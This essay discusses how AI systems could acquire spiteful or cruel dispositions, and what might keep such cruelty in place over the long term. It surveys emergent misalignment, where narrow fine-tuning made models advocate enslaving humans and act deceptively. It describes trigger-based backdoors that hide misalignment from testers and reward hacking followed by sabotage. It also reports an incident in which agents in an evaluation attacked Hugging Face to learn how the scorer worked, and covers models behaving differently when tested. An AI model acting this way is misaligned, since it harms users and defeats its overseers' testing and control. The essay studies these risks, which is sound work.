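
An AI system that refuses to help anyone seize power could provide some of the protection that soldiers now provide when they disobey orders. It would have to refuse the head of the company that built it as well as outsiders. But requiring the system to follow the law gives little protection against an elected leader who changes the law step by step, and anyone who can secretly retrain the system can remove the requirement. Hidden loyalties are especially hard to find if the system behaves normally until it receives a particular signal.

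Whistleblowers can expose a plot as long as some people still know about it. In the example with five plotters, raising each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 30% lowers the chance that the plot stays secret from 77% to 17%. Legal protection and an independent body to report to might make people more willing to speak. These measures won't help if the leader chooses only loyal people, or if AI systems do all the work that would have revealed the plot.

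When authority over an AI system is divided, no one can misuse it alone. Suppose 2% of the people eligible to control a powerful system are malevolent. If one person chosen at random from this group controls it, the risk that this person is malevolent is 2%. If three people chosen independently at random must all agree, the risk that all three are malevolent is 8 in a million. This protection disappears if the first person picks the other two.

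But if everyone must consent, one malevolent person could block a good decision out of spite or demand something in return for agreeing. The chance that at least one of the three is malevolent is almost 6%. Vetoes are therefore safer for decisions where doing nothing causes little harm, such as whether to change whom an AI system obeys, than for decisions where delay is dangerous, such as whether to shut down a system that is attacking people.

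Critics who think institutions matter more than personality can point out that these safeguards work against ambitious, fanatical and malevolent people alike, without requiring anyone to diagnose them. Althaus and Baumann themselves say that many of the most promising political remedies, such as democracy and the separation of powers, probably already exist. In its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours only "sometimes" recommends working on the problem, because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priority areas.

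But institutions also depend on the people in them. PsyPost's *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* describes research by Craig Neumann and colleagues that links dark traits in citizens to less democratic government. People with these traits may weaken democracy, but less democratic government could also foster the traits, as with the earlier findings about corrupt and violent countries.

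How an institution fills its top positions also affects who gets them. Althaus and Baumann note that rulers chosen by lottery would be as likely to be malevolent as everyone else. This could be better than a contest that the most ruthless person usually wins, though a lottery would also ignore competence. An AI company could draw some members of an oversight board at random from a pool of qualified outsiders, so that its chief executive couldn't choose them all.

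## How AI systems could acquire spiteful or cruel dispositions

An AI system could value harm for its own sake even if nobody who builds or controls it is malevolent. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this might happen during training. Hurting others might earn the system a better score, its spite might make others concede, it might copy vengeful people, or it might apply a lesson from training in situations where that lesson does harm. They don't list the possibility that someone makes a cruel system on purpose.

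### Rewards for making others lose

Many AI systems learn partly by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward depends on beating others, a system can gain by hurting them, as firms do when a few of them compete over rank. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes a form of competitive training in which a language model plays two-player word games against itself to improve its reasoning. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a draw gives both zero.

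Under zero-sum rewards, a player who wants to win and a player who wants the opponent to lose make the same moves, so training can't favour one motive over the other. The motives lead to different choices only when both sides can gain. Suppose the system later chooses between 5 for each side and 3 for itself with nothing for the other. It takes the 5 if it learned to seek its own reward, but the 3 if it learned to keep the other side's reward down. By the spite-weight formula, it takes the 3 at any weight above 0.4.

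It is unclear what lesson language models learn from training on constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, has studied whether this training makes models spiteful in other situations, but its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists the work as unpublished.

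Tournaments can reward spite even when the game lets both players gain. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a contest between programs in which a player can sometimes secretly reduce an opponent's score by 100 points without losing any of its own. A program rewarded for its own points has no reason to do this, but one rewarded for its rank always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple games, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent while losing little. It also shrinks as more players enter, unless only two of them have a realistic chance of winning.

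Spite can also benefit a system by changing what others do. In the earlier game where two players each yield or press, opponents who know a system is spiteful may yield out of fear. Macé and colleagues worry that training on many games of this type could favour spite, at least if opponents can detect it.

### Copying vengeful people

Language models first learn to predict a large amount of human writing, which contains many examples of revenge. Developers then train them on example answers and on people's ratings. If a system learns to imitate someone who often retaliates even when he gains nothing, wanting revenge may be a simple way to match his behaviour.

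People refuse low offers in the ultimatum game out of anger, a sense of fairness or spite. Examples of their refusals don't show why they refused, so an AI system that copies them perfectly could have picked up any of these motives, or none. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side's gain must come at the other's expense, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. A system that imitates them might acquire a lasting preference for the other side to lose, not just a mistaken belief that someone could correct.

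### Punishments that training never tests

A system can learn to punish far too harshly because the punishment never happens during training. Suppose two systems play a long repeated game and each earns 3 per round by cooperating. If one cheats, it earns 5 for a single round, then the other punishes it and both earn 1 per round during the punishment. Three rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating, because the cheat loses 6 after gaining only 2.

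A system that punishes cheating forever deters it, and so does a milder one. If nobody cheats in training, both systems get the same score, so training does nothing to make the harsher one milder. Suppose that after training, a partner cheats by mistake with 100 rounds left. The milder system's punishment lowers each side's score by 6, while the harsher system's lowers it by 200.

Macé and colleagues add that AI systems may learn a preference for punishing cheats more easily than they learn to calculate how much punishment deters them. If so, a system might keep punishing when nobody is left to deter. They also suggest that training in groups that compete for scarce resources could lead systems to harm outsiders in particular.

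### A reversed sign

A programming mistake can turn a good objective into a bad one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a language model to continue text in ways that human raters liked. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what the raters liked least.

A bug reversed the sign of the model's reward, which would usually have produced gibberish. But it also reversed the sign of a second term, which penalised the model for straying from natural language, so the model still wrote fluently. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run that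 was going wrong.

There is no reason to think this model wanted to upset anyone. The accident is more worrying as a warning about future systems that care about people's preferences. If such a system values another's gain at half its own, reversing the sign of that value gives it a spite weight of 0.5, and if it understands very well what people want, it would also know how to frustrate them.

### Cruelty on purpose

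A sadist might want an AI system to enjoy cruelty as he does, and a fanatic might want one to punish unbelievers. A government that isn't cruel might also build a vengeful system to make its threats believable, just as it might send a negotiator who hates the other side.

Technical remedies do little to prevent deliberate cruelty, because the person in charge can refuse to use them. Taylor makes this point in *Measurement Research Agenda* about systems that reliably do what their operators want. Such a system would probably help an operator who dislikes spite to remove its own, but an operator who likes spite is unlikely to accept changes that suppress it. Prevention therefore depends mostly on who controls the system.

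Research on the subject could conceivably make things worse. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* raises the worry that studying sadistic AI draws attention to an idea very few people would otherwise have had.

### Narrow training, broad malice

The best evidence about accidental malice comes from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, meaning that they conflicted with what its developers and users would want. The original GPT-4o gave no such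 answers.

In a further experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model did not become misaligned, so the bad code alone wasn't the cause. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger. That model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so someone testing it without the trigger would not have noticed the misalignment.

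Other researchers have since produced the effect with very different material:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Unpopular tastes in music, buildings and so on | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial data | 40.7% |

The last figure comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where the rate was zero before fine-tuning. The three studies did not all use the same questions and scoring, so the table doesn't rank the training sets by danger. In an example from OpenAI, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

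Few of these answers are clearly spiteful. Robbing a bank, for example, is a selfish crime that a reckless adviser would also suggest. The answers were closer to spite in a study by Mia Taylor and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at small tasks such as writing poems. GPT-4.1 then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. But the model neither gained nor gave up anything by answering this way, so its answers reveal little about what it would sacrifice to hurt someone.

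It is also uncertain how often ordinary training has this effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the abstract of an Anthropic study in which a model learned to cheat in some of the company's real coding tasks. The model then cooperated with malicious people and attempted sabotage. But the researchers had first taught it how to cheat, through extra documents or prompts. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding tasks that they could cheat at. Both reliably learned to cheat, but neither became malicious in the same dramatic way.

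### Evil characters inside a model

One explanation is that the model had already learned from its training text how malicious people talk, and fine-tuning made it more likely to talk like one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for signs of this by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a small number of patterns associated with misaligned characters. One, which they called a toxic persona, had the strongest control over the bad behaviour.

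Consistent with this explanation, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Some of the variation in alignment therefore seems to come from what the model learned before fine-tuning.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines a persona as a collection of tendencies that go together. Callousness, manipulation and sadism tend to occur together in people, so they probably do in writing about people too. A model that picks up one of these traits from its training might show the others, even though nobody trained it to.

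In 2025 Anthropic researchers described a way to find and control such traits using what they called persona vectors. They instructed a model to be evil, then to be the opposite, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity. Adding this difference while the model was writing made its answers more evil, and subtracting it made them less so. For this kind of work, *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines the evil persona to include harming people "out of malice and hatred" and getting satisfaction from their pain. This combines hatred with sadism, so we can't tell from a high score for evil which of the two a model is displaying.

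### Playing a cruel character or wanting harm

*Steering at the Source* also lists a humorous persona and a "loser" persona, who feels like a chronic failure. A model that talks like a sadist doesn't necessarily want anyone to suffer, just as one that talks like a loser hasn't necessarily failed at anything. The helpful assistant is a character too. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* compares early ChatGPT to an actor hired to play an AI assistant with only a vague description of the part.

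Taylor proposes a stricter standard for saying that a system prefers an outcome. The system should choose the actions that it expects to bring about that outcome, and do so across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training. The fine-tuned models don't clearly meet this standard. Betley and colleagues found that the models sometimes behaved well, and Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

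Inconsistent cruelty is reassuring only if the model's character keeps changing during a task. Suppose a model acts cruelly 20% of the time and a harmful plan needs ten cruel steps in a row. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds about once in 10 million attempts. If the model instead keeps one character throughout each attempt, the plan succeeds one time in five. The average rate of cruelty across single answers is 20% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

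Whether a model prefers harm or is only playing a cruel character matters less to its victims, because either kind of model could do real damage if it controlled a bank account or a weapon. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in these models operates through personas and not through a hidden agent with different goals, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview. If he is right, a model that always played the same cruel character would be hard to distinguish from one that had a preference for harm.

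### Giving language models money to burn

The economic games described earlier could help identify spite in language models, because players must give up some of their own points to harm others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested several models, including GPT-4o, in games of cooperation and punishment. In one game, the model and a partner start with 100 points each. The model is told that it gave its partner 50 points and that the partner gave it nothing. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In another game, the model can punish as a third party.

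Models that reason at length before answering cooperated less and punished less than models that don't. Punishing meant paying 6 points to remove 30 from a partner who had just behaved selfishly. If the motive were spite, paying would imply that the model values each point the partner loses at more than 0.2 of its own points. But a model that pays may be enforcing a norm or taking revenge, and one that refuses may just be saving its points.

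A money-burning game would give clearer evidence, but published results from language models playing one are hard to find. The partner should have done nothing wrong and have no more money than the model, and the model should have nothing to gain. Researchers could vary the price of destroying the partner's money. A model that pays 1 to destroy 10, but not 1 to destroy 2, has a spite weight between 0.1 and 0.5 if its choices fit the formula. Researchers could also tell the model that the money belongs to nobody. If it still pays, it is probably confused or doing what it thinks the game is about.

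Unlike students, language models have been trained on descriptions of these experiments, and may answer as they predict a person would. Taylor recommends checking whether small changes in wording alter the result and whether different tests of the same trait give consistent results. It would also help to give the model a realistic task, such as negotiating a contract, where harming the other side leaves the model worse off too and nothing suggests an experiment.

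### Harmful acts with other motives

AI systems have already done things that look hostile. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions Microsoft's Bing Chat, which for a short time tended to threaten users and acted jealous of a user's wife. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents with that motive would have had no reason to attack if they'd had an easier way to find out. The attack is good evidence that AI agents can cause serious harm together, but not that they enjoy causing it.

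Results from deliberate searches for bad behaviour are hard to interpret. Anthropic warns that its searches aim to find striking failures, often using details tailored to a particular model, so how often they find failures is weak evidence of how often failures occur in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Changing what training rewards

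Oesterheld proposes that tournament organisers split the entrants into two groups, have each program play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. Hurting an opponent then can't improve a program's rank. With 40 entrants, each program meets 20 opponents instead of 39, so the results are less reliable. The incentive to hurt opponents also returns if outsiders combine the two groups into one ranking that people care about.

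Developers can do something similar by keeping the system that does best at its own task, regardless of how the others score. Macé and colleagues also suggest rewarding systems for benefiting others, but this makes a difference only in games where both sides can gain. In a strictly zero-sum game, if the system's reward is *x*, the other side's is always −*x*. Adding a bonus of 0.2 times the other side's reward changes the system's total to 0.8*x*, so the same moves are still best.

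Replacing zero-sum games altogether would remove the pressure, but developers use them because they teach useful skills. Some safety methods also rely on competition, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot mistakes. Macé and colleagues would keep such methods and accept that developers will resist any change that makes their systems much less capable.

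### Filtering the data

To keep a model from imitating spite, developers can filter out vengeful examples and tell the people who write examples not to retaliate in them without a good reason. This should remove the most clearly spiteful examples, but it won't catch everything. The examples that made GPT-4.1 misaligned in the table were harmless and expressed only tastes that most people don't share. Evans also warns that a model can infer a much broader character from a combination of individually harmless examples.

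Removing every cruel character from the training text might make a model worse at recognising sadists or helping their victims.

### Steering during training

Another approach, "inoculation prompting", aims to stop a model from learning a bad trait while it learns something useful from the same examples. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. The same method also reduced emergent misalignment.

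Anthropic's researchers found that persona vectors can work in a similar way. They added the evil vector during fine-tuning, so the model didn't have to become more evil to fit the examples, and then removed the vector.

The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that after inoculation, prompts similar to the original instruction can still bring out the bad trait. In a comparison across nine set-ups and five families of models, a newer method that strengthens the unwanted trait with a removable component introduced fewer surprising triggers of this kind. But no version of it was best at everything, and versions that kept more of the useful training generally suppressed less of the unwanted trait.

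Steering a model only after it has become misaligned seems less effective. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty cut its misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with one technique and to 20.8% with another. More training can also hide misalignment. In the Anthropic study that Mowshowitz describes, ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned elsewhere. Evans has a similar worry about adding good data, corrective fine-tuning and inoculation.

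Macé and colleagues suggest searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising any spite the system shows in them. Training could then correct harsh punishments that ordinary play never triggers. But if developers use all their tests for training, a good result may show only that the system has learned to pass them. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training.

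### Keeping the ability to refuse

A system that would never punish anyone is easy to exploit, because opponents who know this can offer it almost nothing. For this reason, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* suggests that some spite may be worth keeping as protection against bullying, even while developers try to eliminate sadism.

Macé and colleagues think there is a real but fairly small danger that others will exploit an AI system that has been made less spiteful. Other systems may not be able to tell how spiteful it is, or may have settled on a strategy before they find out, so making it less spiteful wouldn't change their offers much. This argument is weaker if opponents can inspect each other's code or have met many copies of the same system. Macé and colleagues also expect reducing spite to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended. If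 others then exploit the system, people may lose little, because it wasn't pursuing their interests anyway.

A system can also refuse bad offers without being spiteful. Suppose its developers give it a rule to reject anything below 40 out of 100, and opponents can verify the rule. The system then gets at least 40 from any opponent who would rather concede that much than lose the deal. A system with a spite weight of 2/3 would have the same threshold, so the two would behave identically in this negotiation. But only the spiteful one would give up 1 to destroy 5 belonging to someone who had done nothing to it.

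Training a model to resist exploitation may also make it more inclined to punish excessively. Taylor raises this question and proposes testing it directly. A developer could train a model to turn down unfair offers, then check whether it also destroys innocent partners' money and whether it stops punishing once punishment can no longer deter anyone.

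## Whether harmful preferences would last in the long-term future

Spite and sadism would do far more harm if they lasted for thousands or millions of years. So far, death has limited how long any cruel ruler can stay in power, and developers can retrain a cruel AI system as long as they control it. Optimists think people will lose interest in hurting each other as they get richer and think more carefully. Pessimists reply that wealth and technology help cruel people too, and that a cruel ruler could use AI to stop values from changing.

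### Why cruelty might fade

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future people (or AI systems) might want with what we would want after long reflection. The two could be parallel (they want what we would want), anti-parallel (they value exactly what we think is bad), or orthogonal (they value things we don't care about either way).

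If future people reflect on their values, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect those values to end up closer to ours than to the opposite of ours, because future people will probably be more intelligent, know more and have more time to think. If they don't reflect, or an AI system that nobody controls takes over, preferences could drift in any direction. There are so many possible preferences that drift is much more likely to lead to something unrelated to our values than to their exact opposite.

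Preferences matter so much because future people might create conscious digital minds designed to be as happy as possible, or to suffer as much as possible. Such minds would probably experience far more happiness or suffering for the same resources than minds built to do a job. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that sadistic, hateful and vengeful preferences exist today, but they think most of what people want for others is good, though they admit this is hard to quantify. They therefore expect many more happy minds than tormented ones.

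The argument about drift is weaker for spite than for most other goals, because a spiteful agent only has to learn what others want and oppose it, rather than arrive at the opposite of our values by chance. A single reversed sign could produce such an agent. Some agents might also adopt a harmful goal deliberately to make their threats believable.

Wealth could remove one cause of spite, which is scarcity. The Namibian herders destroyed more of each other's income where grazing was poor, so richer people might be less spiteful. But students at European universities also destroyed other people's money, and wealth can't satisfy everyone who wants to be ahead of others. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches how advanced AI could change society, gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival.

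### What a cruel person does with more money

The essay also considers a more general argument for optimism. People soon run out of useful ways to spend money on themselves, but there are always more people to help. Suppose a man's satisfaction is

*U* = ln(*c*) + 0.001 · *g*

where *c* is what he spends on himself and *g* is what he spends on helping others. The logarithm means that each extra unit he spends on himself adds less than the one before. Once he is spending 1,000 on himself, another unit adds only 0.001, the same as a unit spent on others, so he gives away everything beyond that. With a fortune of 1,000 he gives nothing. With a million he gives away 99.9%.

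But the formula also works if *g* is money spent on tormenting prisoners. A sadist whose appetite for cruelty never weakened would spend 99.9% of his fortune on it. *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that the preferences which absorb most of the money may not be altruistic.

Evidence from today's rich is discouraging for those who hope that wealth will make people more generous. The essay estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If great wealth does so little to make people generous, it may also do little to make a mild sadist devote himself to cruelty. Nobody knows whether a sadist's desire for cruelty would weaken as he satisfied it.

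### What reflection can change

Reflection should weaken hatred that depends on a mistake. A man who hates a minority because he thinks it poisoned the wells has less reason to hate it once he learns it didn't. *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that much moral disagreement may come from errors of fact or logic, which AI advisers could correct.

Sadists aren't necessarily making any such error. Retributivists might be, but philosophers have argued for centuries about what people deserve without agreeing. The essay compares reflection to two people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

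People can also restrict what they reflect on. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. A fanatic could ask an AI system how best to punish heretics without asking whether he should. Even if there are objective moral truths, someone who learned them might not care enough to follow them.

Some of today's moral agreement may also depend on outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler who needed no one else's approval would not face such pressure.

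Even if kindness becomes much more common than cruelty, the remaining cruelty could matter a great deal. Suppose future people devote 40 times as many resources to creating happiness as to creating suffering. If both take the same resources to produce, there will be 40 times as much happiness as suffering. But someone who thinks extreme suffering matters 100 times as much as happiness would still judge this future bad. Suffering may also take fewer resources to produce, because a good life may require freedom, friendship and knowledge, while pain alone is enough to make a life terrible.

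### How a ruler could make his values permanent

Lock-in, in which a set of values or a ruling group becomes very hard to displace for a very long time, could preserve cruelty that would otherwise have faded. Suppose that each year a cruel regime has a 1% chance of becoming humane and a 0.5% chance of making its values permanent. It then has about a one in three chance of making them permanent before it becomes humane.

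Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make lock-in technically possible. This would take several steps:

| Step | How to do it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Store the values | Save AI systems or copied human minds that can judge new cases, and keep copies in many places | A worldwide disaster or attack destroys every copy |
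| Build AI systems that pursue them | Test the systems at length and inspect how they work inside | The systems turn out to have other goals |
| Prevent drift | Restart systems from saved versions and have them check each other | New knowledge changes how all the copies interpret the values |
| Stop outsiders from interfering | Watch the population and control all powerful weapons | Hackers or an alien civilisation defeat the regime |

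Storing the values is the easiest step. If each of three copies has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an error at a given point, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3 in a million. More copies would reduce it further. Extra copies don't help if one event damages them all, so a regime would have to spread them across the Earth or into space.

Building suitable AI systems is harder, because nobody yet knows how to give an advanced system exactly the intended goals. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem, because it could settle for AI of roughly human ability, accept slow and expensive safety methods, and ban competing systems.

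Value drift is hard to rule out because an AI system has to keep learning if it is to be useful. Suppose a ruler orders his AI systems to punish all traitors forever. A century later, the systems may have to decide whether a digital copy of a traitor is also a traitor. They could ask a saved version of the ruler's mind, but its answer might depend on how they described the case. A regime could avoid some of these problems by banning philosophy or halting technological progress.

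Many past attempts to make a regime permanent ended quickly. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. Other regimes fell to rebellions, or changed when their leaders died. AI systems don't age, and loyal ones could replace the soldiers and officials who might rebel. But *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. A ruler who stopped aging would therefore still need protection from his rivals.

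These arguments concern what is possible. The claim that a regime could last for millions of years also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, or that one group is already dominant. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* describes its author's own main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy", even though he had argued that this century could determine the very long-term future.

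Lock-in could also protect people, for example by making a ban on torture permanent. But if the wrong values are locked in, we can't count on later generations to correct the mistake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put fairly little weight on the hope that future people could decide against settling space if they saw that it would do more harm than good. Their reason is that most of the harm would probably happen under indifferent or malicious agents, who would be the least likely to stop.

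### Compromise between people who want different things

People with harmful preferences might agree to act on them less. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for complete control. He suggests encouraging compromise through tolerance, democracy, trade, social stability and global governance.

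*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives an example in which Paul cares about poverty and Victoria cares more about animals. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this without the trade, and both think the world is better for it.

*Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to space. If most people wanted a pleasant life in the Milky Way, and a minority wanted to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, the minority could take the other galaxies and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. AI could help by finding such deals and writing unbreakable contracts. The gains would be smaller if both groups valued every extra galaxy as much as the last and wanted to use it in incompatible ways.

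The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to get resources from someone who does. Suppose people put 99% of the universe's resources to good use and spend 1% on carrying out threats that failed. If a unit of harm counts 100 times as much as a unit of good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1. This is why Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the future could be worse than nothing unless someone prevents such threats.

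Threats like these don't require anyone to enjoy harm. The danger is hard to estimate because little research on the subject is public, partly out of fear that discussing threats will encourage them.

Compromise also requires more than one group to have something to offer. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively argues for spreading power fairly widely, because people can then gain by jointly funding things they all value for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. A public that valued harsh punishment could jointly fund it in the same way.

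### When one side wants the exact opposite

Trade works much less well between powers with opposite goals than between powers with different ones. Suppose two powers each own 25 warm planets and 25 cold ones. The first wants happiness, and can produce 2 units of it on each warm planet and 1 on each cold one. The second can produce 2 units of what it wants on each cold planet and 1 on each warm one. They consider swapping planets so that the first owns all the warm ones and the second owns all the cold ones.

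If the second power wants monuments, the swap benefits both. If it wants suffering, the first power's score is happiness minus suffering and the second's is the exact opposite, so no swap can benefit both.

| The second power wants | First power's score | Second power's score |
|---|---|---|
| Monuments | Rises from 75 to 100 | Rises from 75 to 100 |
| Suffering | Stays at 0 | Stays at 0 |

With opposite goals, the swap increases both happiness and suffering by 25, so neither power is better off. Peace doesn't benefit them either. If a war destroyed half of each side's planets of each kind, both scores would still be zero. No agreement can help both sides, because whatever raises one score lowers the other by the same amount.

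The powers can make a deal if they also want something else. Suppose each could instead use planets for its own comfort, which it values at 1 unit per planet. If they agree to use all the planets this way, each scores 50 instead of zero. But each would gain by secretly going back to its old goal on the planets that suit it best, so they would need an enforceable contract.

Fear of defeat could also lead to a deal. If a war would leave one side with everything, two cautious powers might both prefer a guaranteed draw to an even chance of total victory or defeat.

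Two people's goals are rarely completely opposed, since even a sadist usually wants comfort and safety too. Complete opposition is easier to imagine between AI systems, because a system could have a single goal and nothing else to bargain over.

### Three ways cruelty could last

Cruelty could last because one ruler enjoys it, because many people think it is just, or because an AI system has learned to value being ahead of others.

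| | What sustains it | What could end it | What others could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler's private sadism | His enjoyment and his hold on power | Death, boredom or overthrow | Money or safety, if he still needs them |
| A shared belief in retribution | Teaching, law and public approval | Persuasion or a change in the culture | An apology or a symbolic concession |
| An AI system trained to be ahead | Exact copying and continued competition | Retraining, or an end to the competition | Anything it values besides its lead |

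A ruler's sadism is probably the hardest of these to preserve, because he wants his own pleasure, and AI systems that kept tormenting people after his death would give him none. He could try to preserve a copy of his mind, but *AGI and Lock-in* notes that copies of a person might come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. His sadism would therefore probably last only as long as he or a copy stayed in power. We have experiments showing that some people enjoy hurting others, and anecdotes about cruel dictators, but no evidence about what a sadist would want after 500 years, so any prediction rests on judgement alone.

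A belief in retribution can easily outlive the people who hold it. Someone who thinks that punishing the wicked is good in itself can want it to continue after their own death, and can write down rules for others to follow. The evidence that many people hold such beliefs is also better, and includes the surveys about hell described earlier. But the American surveys that found little change in belief cover only 14 years, far less than the periods at issue here. Whether such beliefs would survive centuries of reflection is again a matter of judgement.

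An AI system is the easiest of the three to preserve exactly, but it is uncertain whether training would make it value being ahead of its rivals for its own sake. If it did, a system that wanted more resources than its rivals would have nothing left to take from them once they had none, but one that wanted to be happier than them could keep increasing its lead by making them suffer.

Models of competition show that agents rewarded for their rank can gain by harming others, and experiments with language models show that training on a narrow task can make them malicious in other ways. Neither shows that a system trained to be ahead would continue to make sacrifices to hurt others after the competition ended, though researchers could test this.
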